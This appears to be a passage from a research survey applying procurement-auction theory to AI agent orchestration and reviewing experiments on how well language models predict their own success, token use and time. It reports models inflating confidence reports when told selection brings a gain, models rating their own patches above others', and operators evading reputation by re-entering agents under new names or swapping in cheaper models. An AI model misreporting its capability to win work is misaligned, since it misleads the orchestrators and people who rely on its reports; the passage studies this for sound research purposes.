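Burguet, Ganuza and Hauk (2012), in *Limited liability and mechanism design in procurement*, prove that a buyer who can't observe firms' finances can't design an auction that favours financially sound ones. Under any incentive-compatible rule, a weaker firm is at least as likely to win as a stronger one. At any given price, the weaker firm has less to lose if costs turn out high, so it will accept a larger price cut for the same improvement in its chance of winning.

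If bankruptcies are very expensive for the buyer, the best rule is a fixed price and a random draw, which at least doesn't favour financially weak firms. Some randomness can help even when bankruptcies cost the buyer nothing extra. In an example from the working paper by Burguet, Ganuza and Hauk (2009), 80% of firms are sound, 10% have modest assets and 10% have none. Treating sound firms and those with modest assets alike, instead of always choosing the poorest bidder, reduces each bidder's expected profit by 40%. A firm with no assets can always imitate one with modest assets, so the buyer has to pay it enough not to. Lowering the modest firms' chance of winning makes imitation less attractive, so the buyer can pay less. But when 80% of firms have no assets, the same change raises expected profits slightly.

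Burguet and colleagues conclude that a price floor is never the right way to limit competition in their setting when default has no extra cost, whereas Lopomo and colleagues build their design around one. In Lopomo and colleagues' model, a cheap supplier does poor work whatever it is paid, so the buyer mainly wants to avoid selecting it. In Burguet and colleagues' model, any firm would finish the job if it had enough money, and a floor that puts the poorest firms on an equal footing raises the profits they can demand without making a financially sound firm more likely to win. A weak AI model resembles the cheap supplier, because paying its operator more won't improve its work. An operator that cuts back on computing time when a job becomes unprofitable is closer to the underfunded firm.

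Buyers of construction work often require a performance bond, which commits a specialised insurer, the surety, to finish the job or pay compensation if the builder fails. In the example with three firms, a surety that covered the whole overrun for the firm with no assets would face a 20% chance of paying 50, so it would have to charge at least 10. The firm would then need to bid 100, the same as a solvent rival, so it would lose its advantage.

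The calculation assumes that the surety can tell how weak the firm is. Calveras and colleagues argue that sureties have the experience to judge this and a strong incentive to do so, because they lose money when they guarantee a bad builder. They find that bonds reduce and sometimes eliminate reckless bids, but that the American practice of covering 100% of the contract price can be excessive. Large bonds can also exclude good firms. According to ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value*, an article in the American construction trade press, bond requirements on the largest projects have in effect priced out potential bidders, and some states have lowered the required bond to a quarter or a third of the project's cost.

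Raising the penalties for bad work without making sure that bidders can pay them may backfire. Ganuza and Gómez (2020) call this the liability curse in *Procurement and Accidents*. If a firm faces a 10% chance of an accident and the law adds 100 to the damages, a solvent firm has to raise its bid by 10. A firm that would go bankrupt anyway has little reason to raise its bid. Under the tougher law, the contract can therefore go to a firm that is poorer and less efficient than its rivals.

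### What happened when Italian buyers changed the rules

Italian public bodies adopted first-price auctions for public works at different times. In these auctions, the lowest bidder wins and receives the price it bid. Decarolis (2014), in *Awarding price, contract performance, and bids screening*, used the differences in timing to estimate how the auctions affected prices and performance. Winning prices fell, but at least half of the savings disappeared when winners renegotiated their contracts. Some authorities checked whether the lowest bid was credible before accepting it. This prevented performance from getting worse but reduced the initial savings by a third and delayed the award.

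On these figures, if a first-price auction reduced the winning price by €9 million, the buyer would keep at most €4.5 million of that saving without screening and about €6 million with it, before accounting for the delay. So screening seems to have helped, though perhaps not much where time was short. The study can't show whether the firms that renegotiated had planned to or had underestimated their costs. Either way, a low bid was a poor guide to the final price because the bidder could revise it later.

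To avoid suspiciously cheap offers, Italian authorities also used average-bid auctions, which award the contract to the bidder closest to the average bid. Decarolis (2017), in *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions*, estimates that this format would fail to select the lowest bidder about two-thirds of the time. Bidders try to guess the average and submit almost identical bids, so the choice among them is close to random. Lopomo and colleagues nevertheless cite related work by Decarolis in which delays and cost overruns were lower under the average-bid format, as one would expect if the lowest bidders tend to be the worst builders.

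Average-bid auctions can also keep prices high. If everyone bids the same high price, nobody can gain by undercutting the others, because the rules discard a bid far from the rest. Lopomo and colleagues calculate that their auction with a fixed floor would have served the Italian government better than the first-price format. They describe the potential savings as nontrivial, but the estimate depends on their assumptions about how much the government values quality.

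Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, studied a large Italian utility company whose auctions had depended on price alone. The company announced that it would score its suppliers' work and count the scores in future auctions. Its auditors assessed 136 parameters, and suppliers' average compliance rose from 25% to 90%.

That is a much larger effect than screening had on public works, and suppliers didn't have to predict their own quality. They were already able to do better work and now had a reason to. However, the result comes from a single company, and suppliers may have concentrated on whatever the auditors measured. For AI agents, the improvement would depend on how much of their failure comes from lack of effort. If an agent isn't capable of fixing a bug, a rating won't change that, but it can help an orchestrator avoid choosing that agent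 again.

### Choosing without payments

An orchestrator inside a company usually cannot pay or fine its agents. The closest human case is a manager who must assign a project to one of several divisions that all want it.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) found the best rule for a principal that can check an agent's claim, at a cost, before choosing who gets the job. As Fershtman describes it in *Dynamic Delegation* (2017), the principal picks a favoured agent and a threshold in advance. If all the other agents report values below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the job without a check. Otherwise, the principal checks the agent with the highest report and gives that agent the job only if the claim is true.

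If each of two agents is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the principal, and a check costs 8, the best threshold is 40. When the other agent is worth exactly 40, the better of the two is worth 58 on average, or 50 after the cost of the check. The favoured agent is also worth 50 on average without a check, so the principal is indifferent between checking and not checking. The rule gives the principal an average of 60.8, compared with 58.7 from always checking the highest claim and 50 from choosing blindly.

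No agent gains by overstating under this rule. An agent that isn't favoured can win only with a claim that the principal will check. The favoured agent either wins whatever it says or has to pass a check. An orchestrator could apply the same idea by keeping a default agent for each kind of task and testing a challenger only when its claim is high enough to justify a test. The rule assumes that a check reveals the truth, but an agent's chance of fixing a particular bug is harder to verify than a division's budget.

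Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex Post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study a principal that learns the winner's real value only after assigning the job and can take back only part of what the winner gained. If the penalty removes 60% of the gain, a liar keeps 40%. An agent with a 10% chance of winning honestly would then do better with a false claim that wins half the time, because a 50% chance of keeping 40% of the gain is worth as much as a 20% chance of keeping all of it. To keep the weakest agents honest, the principal must give them at least 40% of the strongest agents' chance of winning.

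With many agents, the best rule is to shortlist every agent whose claim exceeds a threshold, plus a random fraction of the rest (40% in this example), and then choose from the shortlist at random. With few agents, the principal chooses the agent with the highest claim, but treats all claims above a certain level as equal, and likewise all claims below a lower level. In both cases, the principal deliberately chooses some poor agents, because otherwise they would have nothing to lose by lying. The smaller the penalty, the more often it has to do this, and with no penalty it might as well choose at random.

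In Fershtman's own model, the prospect of future work replaces penalties. A principal has a stream of projects and two agents, and before each project both agents state whether they are suited to it. A suited agent is more likely to succeed, but an unsuited one sometimes does. Agents benefit from their own successes and lose nothing by failing, so with only one project, both would claim to be suited.

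Under his "maximal-priority" rule, one agent is the favourite. The favourite gets the project if both agents ask for it or if neither does. If only one asks, that agent gets it. The favourite keeps its position until it fails at a project, and then the other agent becomes the favourite.

In one set of Fershtman's parameters, suited agents succeed 80% of the time, unsuited agents 20%, and a success in the next round is worth 80% as much as one now. If each agent is suited to half of the projects, being the favourite from the next round onwards is worth about 0.29 of a success today. A favourite that asks for a project it isn't suited to gains 0.20 of a success on average, but has an 80% chance of losing its position, an average loss of about 0.24, so it does better to let the other agent have the project.

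The favourite loses its position even if it fails at a project it never asked for. This keeps the other agent honest. If neither agent is suited to a project and the other agent stays silent, the favourite has to take it and will probably fail, which makes the silent agent the new favourite. Fershtman proves that this rule gets every project to the best-suited agent whenever that is possible under a rule that gives agents reason to be honest even if they know each other's reports. The principal doesn't need to know what either agent specialises in.

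Specialisation weakens the incentive to report honestly, because the favourite's advantage matters only when the agents' reports don't settle who should get the project. With the same success rates, the rule barely works for agents suited to 75% of the projects in their own field and 25% of those in the other's. Being the favourite is then worth 0.25 of a success, so the expected loss from a false claim equals the 0.20 gain. If the agents are more specialised, no such rule always selects the right one. If they are very specialised, their reports become useless, and the principal can only send each project to the specialist in that field. That isn't a serious loss when the specialist is nearly always the right choice, so asking agents about their suitability is most useful when their abilities overlap.

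### Workers who misjudge themselves

Bidders in these models know their own ability, even if the buyer doesn't. But in Sautmann's *Contracts for Agents with Biased Beliefs* (2009), workers misjudge their ability and employers know it. Suppose a worker has a 55% chance of producing a good result but believes it is 75%. A bonus of 40 for a good result costs the employer 22 on average, while the worker values it at 30. The employer can therefore attract the worker with a large bonus and less fixed pay, and keep the difference. An underconfident worker undervalues the bonus, so the employer does better by offering more fixed pay.

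Sautmann tested this with 92 people in a laboratory at New York University. They took a ten-question trivia quiz and guessed their own scores. The most overconfident quarter and the most underconfident quarter became workers, in separate groups, and everyone else became an employer. The overconfident workers had scored 4.3 on average and guessed 5.7, while the underconfident ones had scored 6.4 and guessed 4.1. Employers saw the scores and guesses of the workers in their group but didn't know which worker they were dealing with. They offered one wage for a good result and another for a bad one. A worker who accepted could pay to improve the odds of a good result, which also depended on the worker's quiz score. In the control rounds, randomly assigned numbers replaced the scores and both sides saw them, so nobody's self-image mattered.

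Sautmann compared the two groups across both kinds of round, using the early rounds because workers gradually learned from their results. Self-confidence lowered the expected wages of overconfident workers by 20.6 points relative to underconfident ones and raised their employers' expected profit by 23.7 points, about 36% of the average. Employers gained this profit mainly by changing the overall level of pay. They rarely adjusted the bonus, although Sautmann estimates that the most profitable contract would have paid overconfident workers 90 for a good result and nothing for a bad one.

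Overconfidence was therefore profitable for employers, much as it is harmless to the principal under SingleTask. But the employers had reliable information about their workers' real scores, and the workers bore the losses from bad deals. An orchestrator that has neither good records nor an agent that can bear losses will have to absorb the losses from overconfidence. The workers also began to correct their beliefs within about 15 rounds, which a language model won't do unaided.

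### Agents that can be copied, renamed or replaced

Scoring auctions should work at least as well for software as for roads when the quality being scored is a deadline, a response time or a limit on running costs. An orchestrator can measure these automatically and refuse to pay for a missed target. It can't do the same for a stated chance of success, so bidders need some other incentive to state it honestly.

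An agent has no assets of its own, so it is the extreme case of the builder that bids 90. Whether it bids recklessly depends on what its operator stands to lose. Calveras and colleagues observe that construction firms can easily close and reopen because they subcontract everything, and opening a new account for an AI agent is easier still. A deposit or bond for each job avoids this problem because it pays out even if the agent changes accounts. A surety might also find the risk easier to judge than in construction, since it could run an agent on a thousand sample tasks before setting its price.

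Copying an agent undermines the rules that rely on a lottery. If an operator enters the same agent under ten names and a rival enters one, a random draw gives the operator a 91% chance of winning instead of 50%. This affects price floors, fixed-price draws and the random shortlist. Fershtman's rule has a similar weakness, because it punishes one agent by rewarding the other. If both belong to the same operator, a failure moves the work from one to the other. A principal that uses any of these rules has to know who operates each agent and count all of an operator's copies as one bidder.

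Ratings and the promise of future work are effective only if an agent keeps its name. The Italian utility's suppliers could hardly return as strangers after a bad audit, but an agent can return under a new name. Reputation systems can remove the benefit of doing so by starting newcomers at the bottom, but this also delays the use of agents that really are new and better.

Replacement causes the opposite problem, since the name stays the same while the agent changes. An operator that earns a good rating with an expensive model can switch to a cheaper one and keep the rating, at least until failures accumulate. A builder can send its worst crew once it has won the contract, but a client who visits the site may notice. Checking a claim before assigning the job, as in Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman's rule, doesn't depend on the agent's name or history, but the orchestrator has to make sure that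 the agent it tested is the one that does the work.

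## Experiments on whether models can predict their own success

Most of the contracts and auctions described so far assume that bidders know their own chances of success. Researchers can check this for language models by asking a model for a forecast, running the task and comparing the forecast with the result. In nearly all of these experiments, the model gained nothing from a higher forecast, so the experiments measure errors of judgement and can't show whether a model would exaggerate to win work. They also can't rule out that training has given a model a habit of sounding confident.

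### Forecasts made before starting

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench. For each task, the researchers asked the model how likely it was to solve the task in a single attempt, and warned it that failing later would be a very serious mistake. They used a separate prompt to have the model attempt the task. They switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, because a model could otherwise solve the whole task before estimating its chances.

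Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Barkan and colleagues measure this discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen task the model solved had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones and seemed to discriminate better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, so more capable models aren't reliably better at predicting their own success.

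In the April 2026 results from *MarketBench*, by contrast, five of the six models gave average forecasts below their pass rates, and only Gemini's average forecast was above its pass rate. Pass rates on the benchmark's 93 bugs ranged from 75% to 81%, while average forecasts ranged from 61% to 93%.

| Model | Average forecast | Pass rate | Brier skill | Tokens forecast (thousands) | Tokens used (thousands) |
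|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 0.060 | 14.8 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 0.018 | 18.3 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | −0.111 | 1.8 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | −0.195 | 2.9 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | −0.111 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | −0.305 | 2.6 | 28.3 |

Only the two Claude models had positive Brier skill, and theirs was barely above zero. For the other four, an orchestrator would do better to ignore the forecasts and assume the model's average pass rate on every bug. Underconfidence lowered skill as much as overconfidence did. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts were 12 points too high on average and GPT-5.2-pro's were 13 points too low, and the two models had the same skill.

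Task difficulty probably explains much of the contrast with Barkan and colleagues' results. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested close relatives of the same models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines across about four files. Before any work began, a copy of each model, which could read the code but not run or change it, estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed.

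| Model | Forecast on SWE-bench Lite | Pass rate | Forecast on SWE-bench Pro | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% | 99% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version on Pro) | 63.2% | 80.6% | 70% | 35% |

Opus 4.5's pass rate was 54 points lower on the harder tasks, but its average forecast fell only from 76.5% to 64%, and Gemini's rose. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and tools, but the forecasts seem to depend more on the model than on how hard the tasks are. A model whose forecasts change little with difficulty will look underconfident on easy tasks and far too confident on hard ones. An orchestrator that learned from SWE-bench Lite to raise GPT-5.2's forecasts would make them even less accurate on harder tasks.

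Discrimination was weak on the harder tasks too. AUROC was 0.64 for Claude, 0.62 for GPT and 0.53 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, the margins of error are wide, and GPT's true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75. Asking several models didn't help much. If a forecast above 50% counts as predicting success, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

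### Forecasts of cost and time

An agent that quotes a price for a job also needs to predict its cost. All six models in *MarketBench* underestimated the number of tokens they would use, GPT-5.2-pro by a factor of 1.5 and Gemini by a factor of 31. The paper's text gives the median ratio of forecast to actual tokens as 0.02, but Fradkin gives it as 0.2 in *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*. The figures for each model are therefore safer to rely on than the median.

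Part of the error may come from the setup, as with GPT-5.2's low forecasts of success. A model that expected to write a single patch, rather than run tests and revise its work in the richer scaffold, would have forecast far fewer tokens. Another April 2026 study, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had models predict their token use before coding tasks and concluded that such predictions remain fundamentally hard for frontier models.

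Newer models make the opposite mistake about time and usually overestimate how long they will need. In October 2026, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three models how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, which included science questions, office work and automated research, and then ran the tasks without a time limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too high on 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's on 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's on 63%. The median forecast was 15 minutes for each model, but the median run took 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable.

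These forecasts were still useful because they rose roughly in proportion to actual running time. Sol's were about three times too long on average, for both short and long tasks. An orchestrator could remove most of the bias by dividing its forecasts by three, although individual forecasts would still be too long or too short.

The studies used different models, tasks and scaffolds, so the contrast between tokens and minutes doesn't necessarily mean that models have improved or that they misjudge the two in opposite directions. But an orchestrator can't assume that an agent's errors about its success and its resource use will be in the same direction. Gemini 3 Pro was too optimistic about both, while GPT-5.2 was too pessimistic about its success and too optimistic about its resource use.

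### How a wrong forecast changes a bid

Fradkin and Krishnan simulated what their models' forecasts would do in an auction. They didn't ask the models to name prices. Instead, they calculated the lowest success payment at which an agent would expect to break even if it had to pay $2 for every failure:

bid = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

where p is the stated chance of success. Each model bid alone against a reserve price, the most the buyer would pay, which the simulation drew at random between $0 and $1. If the bid was below the reserve, the agent got the job and would receive the reserve price for a success. As in a Vickrey auction, an agent that knew its chances could do no better than bid its break-even price.

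Ignoring token costs, Gemini's average forecast of 92.9% implies a break-even bid of about $0.15. GPT-5.2's average of 63.2% implies one of about $1.16, which is above every possible reserve price. Both models actually passed 80.6% of the tasks, and the break-even bid at that pass rate is about $0.48. An agent that always bid $0.48 would win 52% of its auctions.

In the simulation, Gemini won 84.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. GPT-5.2 won only because its forecasts varied and some were above two-thirds, which brings the bid below $1. GPT-5.2-pro won 5.3%, and the remaining models won between 22% and 29%. Two agents with identical pass rates thus got very different amounts of work because they gave different forecasts of their own success.

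Fradkin and Krishnan compare each model's profit with what it could have earned if it had known which tasks it would solve and had bid only on those. GPT-5.2 made $0.006 per task, against a possible $0.385. Gemini's reported profit was $0.303, against a possible $0.391, but this figure can't include the penalties for its failures. If Gemini failed 19.4% of the jobs it won, it would earn about $0.393 per task from its successes and lose about $0.328 in penalties, leaving roughly $0.065 before token costs.

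The published figure is close to the result of crediting Gemini with the reserve price minus its bid for each success and nothing for each failure. That calculation treats the bid as covering the risk of failure, which it does only if the forecast is right. By the earlier arithmetic, an agent with Gemini's pass rate would make about $0.108 per task by bidding $0.48. Gemini's overconfidence therefore won it more jobs but cost it about 40% of the profit that a calibrated agent could expect.

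GPT-5.2 gave up nearly all of that profit by staying out of the market. The buyer also lost a capable supplier. The auction's results would not have revealed the mistake, because an agent that doesn't get the job produces no evidence that it would have succeeded.

### Learning from past results

Sautmann's quiz-takers began to correct their opinions of themselves after about 15 rounds. Barkan and colleagues looked for similar learning in language models by offering them nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Earlier tasks, submissions and results stayed in the conversation. The researchers instructed the model to maximise its profit and to take past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

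To build the contracts, the researchers found 271 BigCodeBench tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They adjusted the set slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Nine contracts can be solvable or unsolvable in 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and the researchers ran all of them, filling each with randomly chosen tasks. Half of the contracts were therefore solvable. A model that accepted every contract would make nothing on average, and one that predicted its success perfectly would make $0.50 per contract.

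The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate, and its average profit stayed near zero. Ability alone doesn't explain the difference, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

The models that improved did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts, and they hardly got better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model at first accepts every contract, then declines those with its lowest forecasts of success, so that it accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the others. Its average profit rises from zero to $0.20 per contract, even though its ranking of the tasks hasn't changed.

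Forecasts fell much less than acceptance rates. After eight contracts, every model's average forecast was still above 50%, although half the contracts were impossible. An orchestrator that looked only at the forecasts would have missed most of what Sonnet 3.5 had learned, because the learning affected which contracts the model accepted.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices fitted their forecasts. At each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a cut-off in the forecast chance of success above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs predicted nearly all of the decisions. The models therefore chose roughly rationally given their forecasts, and lost money because the forecasts were too high.

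An agent that cares only about its average profit should accept these contracts whenever its chance of success is above 50%. The models' cut-offs were higher, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. A model with a cut-off of 70%, for example, weighs losing $1 about 2.3 times as heavily as gaining $1, because a 70% chance of the gain only just makes up for a 30% chance of the loss. Contracts like SingleTask assume risk neutrality, so they would give such a model a reason to avoid jobs it should take.

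But a high cut-off could also mean that a model forecasts a 70% chance of success and acts as if the chance were 50%. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a stated forecast may differ from the confidence that guides a model's choices, though they take the close fit between forecasts and choices as a sign that models' reports are reliable. If a model does discount its own forecasts, an orchestrator could get better information by offering it a bet than by asking for a number.

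The contracts also leave out the orchestrator's problem of choosing between agents. Either all the models could solve a given task or none could, so a model could do well simply by recognising difficult tasks. That skill helps to decide whether a job is worth attempting, but not which agent should attempt it.

Fradkin and Krishnan used fewer resources to teach models about themselves, by putting a summary of each model's past results in its prompt. The summary also showed how far the model had underestimated its token use and, if it had attempted at least five other bugs from the same software project, how it had done on those.

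The summary brought the average forecast close to the actual pass rate and raised Brier skill across the six models from −0.107 to −0.022, which is still slightly worse than always predicting the average pass rate. In the simulated auctions, work shifted from Gemini towards the OpenAI models, but average profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. Fradkin explains that the summary corrected the models' overall confidence but gave them little information about the particular bug.

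That explanation fits the Brier skill, but the profit figures are weak evidence for it. Gemini accounted for about 60% of the six models' combined profit before the change, and the published measure appears to leave out its penalties. More caution would therefore lower Gemini's measured profit even if it raised its actual earnings, so the summary may have been worth more than the simulation suggests.

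### Forecasts during and after the work

An agent should be better able to predict its success after it has looked at the problem and tried something. Barkan and colleagues tested this with ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a vetted set of real software issues. A model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or some code, and after each one it gave a new forecast of its chance of success. The prompt said that the researchers were judging the accuracy of the forecasts, not whether the model fixed the issue, which gave the models a reason to be candid.

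All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Just four models were clearly better at telling successes from failures after the work than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

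Extra information can mislead a model, as the Sonnet models' forecasts show. Early on, their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve, which made their forecasts better at separating those tasks from the ones they would fail. Later, their confidence also rose gradually on the tasks they would fail, and that improvement disappeared. An orchestrator would have learned more by asking these models for a forecast after a few steps than by waiting until they had nearly finished.

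Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in average confidence. They stopped each run a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through and had a copy of the model assess the work so far. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below its actual pass rate of 27%. Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. An orchestrator that abandoned jobs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as those that were going to fail. Gemini was a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

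The difference may have to do with which copy of the model made the forecast. Barkan and colleagues asked the copy doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy to review the work and look for signs of confusion. Almost all long debugging sessions contain some confusion, including successful ones.

Good discrimination scores during a task can also be misleading. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) warns that a score pooled across tasks and steps mixes real foresight with task difficulty and how far the agent has got. If hard tasks take more steps and fail more often, a model that simply lowered its forecast of success at every step would appear to foresee failure.

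Seeing the finished work didn't improve the forecasts in Kaddour and colleagues' study either. When a copy of the model reviewed the final patch, its average forecast was 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude, still far above their pass rates. For all three models, these forecasts were slightly worse at separating successes from failures than those made before the work began, although the differences were not statistically significant.

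One of their examples, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, suggests a reason. Before starting, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of an internal setting that it couldn't look up. After reading a plausible patch, the reviewing copy estimated 82%, but the patch failed. The reviewer had judged whether the code looked sensible and overlooked its dependence on the setting's exact name.

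Kaddour and colleagues then told reviewers to look for bugs before giving a forecast. This reduced average overconfidence from 39 points to 26 for GPT, from 55 to 40 for Gemini and from 34 to 20 for Claude, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's forecasts fell equally for good and bad patches, so an orchestrator could have achieved the same benefit at no extra cost by subtracting a fixed amount from each original forecast. Claude and Gemini lowered their forecasts more for bad patches, which suggests that looking for bugs helped them distinguish good patches from bad ones, but again the sample was too small to be sure.

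Models released later in 2026 still misjudge their own success. In preliminary tests, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had models rebuild existing programs from scratch and then guess their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average, often choosing a number near 80 regardless of their actual score. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, sometimes in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed more than 10 points too low.

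Opus 5's underestimates and the older models' overestimates may both come from a tendency to guess in the eighties, largely regardless of how well the work went. Opus 5 gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. A guess in that range is too high for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which passed 60% to 65% of the tests. On one very difficult program where the work went badly, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed lower, at around 70, but their real scores were 7 and 14.5.

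Hidden tests give a definite score to compare with a model's prediction, but much office work doesn't. The research group Epoch AI has been testing models on tasks from its own staff's work. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), these include graphic design and planning research projects, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its employees. Any of these models that had predicted it would match Epoch's staff would therefore have been wrong, but discovering this takes more work than running a set of tests.

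Some models may also favour their own work when grading, but Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest that not all do. In a test with 25 tasks, GPT's forecasts were on average 23 points higher for its own patches than for Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points above its own. An orchestrator that lets an agent with GPT's bias choose between its own work and someone else's can end up with the worse of the two.

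### A market that used the forecasts

Fradkin and Krishnan ran a working market on 50 of the bugs, with the six *MarketBench* models bidding against one another. If the highest-scoring bidder failed, a different model could make a second attempt. The market fixed 29 bugs, while GPT-5.2 alone fixed 24 in the same scaffold. The market's total included 11 bugs that GPT-5.2 alone missed, but GPT-5.2 alone fixed 6 that the market didn't, so the difference could easily be chance.

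The market's advantage could have come from its bidding or from having six models to draw on. To separate the two, Fradkin and Krishnan replaced the auction with a central router, a single call to GPT-5.2-pro that assigned the work based on the tasks, the names of the available models, some hints about cost and summaries of past performance. The router produced 27 fixes, while a new run of the market under matching conditions produced 23. The first run's advantage therefore probably came from having several models rather than from their bids.

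Gemini was the main reason for the market's lower score in the second run. It bid aggressively, won many jobs and often failed them. In the market, a model could win work by stating a high chance of success, so the bids alone can't show whether Gemini was mistaken or trying to win. But its forecasts had averaged 92.9% when there was no job to win, so error is enough to explain the bids.

A third version of the market gave each model its own record and a stricter rule for using it. The model had to start from its past pass rate, subtract any past overconfidence, and raise its estimate only if something about the current bug made it easier than usual. This market fixed 28 bugs, five more than the matching run without the records, but the original market and its rerun differed by six under nominally the same rules. A trial of 50 bugs is too small to show whether the router or the improved market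 is better.

The scaffold made a bigger difference than any of the bidding rules. When GPT-5.2 worked alone through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with twice the time limit, it fixed 35 of the same 50 bugs. It also used 321 million tokens, about 55 times as many as the first market run. An agent's chance of success depends heavily on how much computing it can use, and a bid that states a single probability leaves that out. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that agents should eventually bid by listing their chance of success at each level of spending. Agents would then have to forecast their success at many budgets, which may be difficult because most of the models tested couldn't do so reliably for one.

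## Experiments in which the report decides who is chosen

Gemini's aggressive bids in the bug-fixing market may have been honest mistakes. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested for deliberate exaggeration by holding agents' beliefs fixed and varying only what they stood to gain. Groups of six agents competed for two places.

### The same answer under different stakes

The main task was web retrieval. For each of 200 queries, six agents proposed documents, and the orchestrator used those from the two agents that reported the highest confidence. Four agents ran on Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and two ran on the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

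The researchers recorded each agent's proposal, its supporting evidence and its confidence that the proposal was relevant. They then kept all of this fixed and asked the same model for its confidence again. The neutral prompt only repeated the question. The second prompt described a gain from being selected, and the third described both that gain and a Brier score that rewarded accuracy. The agents couldn't improve their proposals between the two answers, so any difference between conditions had to come from what the prompt said about payoffs.

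| Condition | Change in confidence, compared with neutral | Average distance from first answer | Eligible agents crossing the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral repeat | 0 | 0.185 | 0% |
| Gain from selection | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Gain from selection, plus Brier score | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

Confidence runs from 0 to 1 here, and an agent was eligible if its first answer was too low to win a place. The neutral repeat matters because models gave noticeably different answers when nothing was at stake. With 1,200 reports in each condition, however, the rise of 0.218 (95% confidence interval 0.196 to 0.249) is unlikely to be due to chance.

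The result shows that models respond to a payoff described to them, but it is weaker evidence that they would look for one themselves. The prompt in the second condition stated a benefit for exaggeration and no penalty, so a model might have treated the prompt as a request for a high number.

When agents misreport their capabilities, the orchestrator ends up with worse agents. Zhou and colleagues simulated this by having software choose the report that maximized each agent's reward. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, neither of the two selected agents had a relevant proposal for 65% of the queries. That figure was 46% when the agents reported almost exactly what they believed.

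*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) uses a simpler simulation to show that relying on exaggerated claims can be worse than ignoring claims. Three of its ten agents overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45 and won every task. The average quality was 0.55, compared with 0.68 when agents were chosen at random. These figures follow from the assumption that the exaggerators were mostly poor agents, so they illustrate the danger but don't show how common it is.

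### Why a scoring rule isn't enough

When the score is an agent's only payoff, a proper scoring rule gives the agent its best expected payoff for reporting what it believes. If an agent believes its chance of success is q and reports r, its expected squared error is (r − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the report, so the agent does best by setting r equal to q. Exaggerating by d lowers its expected payoff by η × d², where η is the weight the platform gives to the score.

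Winning a place brings a fixed gain, b, however small the exaggeration that secured it. Lying therefore pays whenever

b > η × d².

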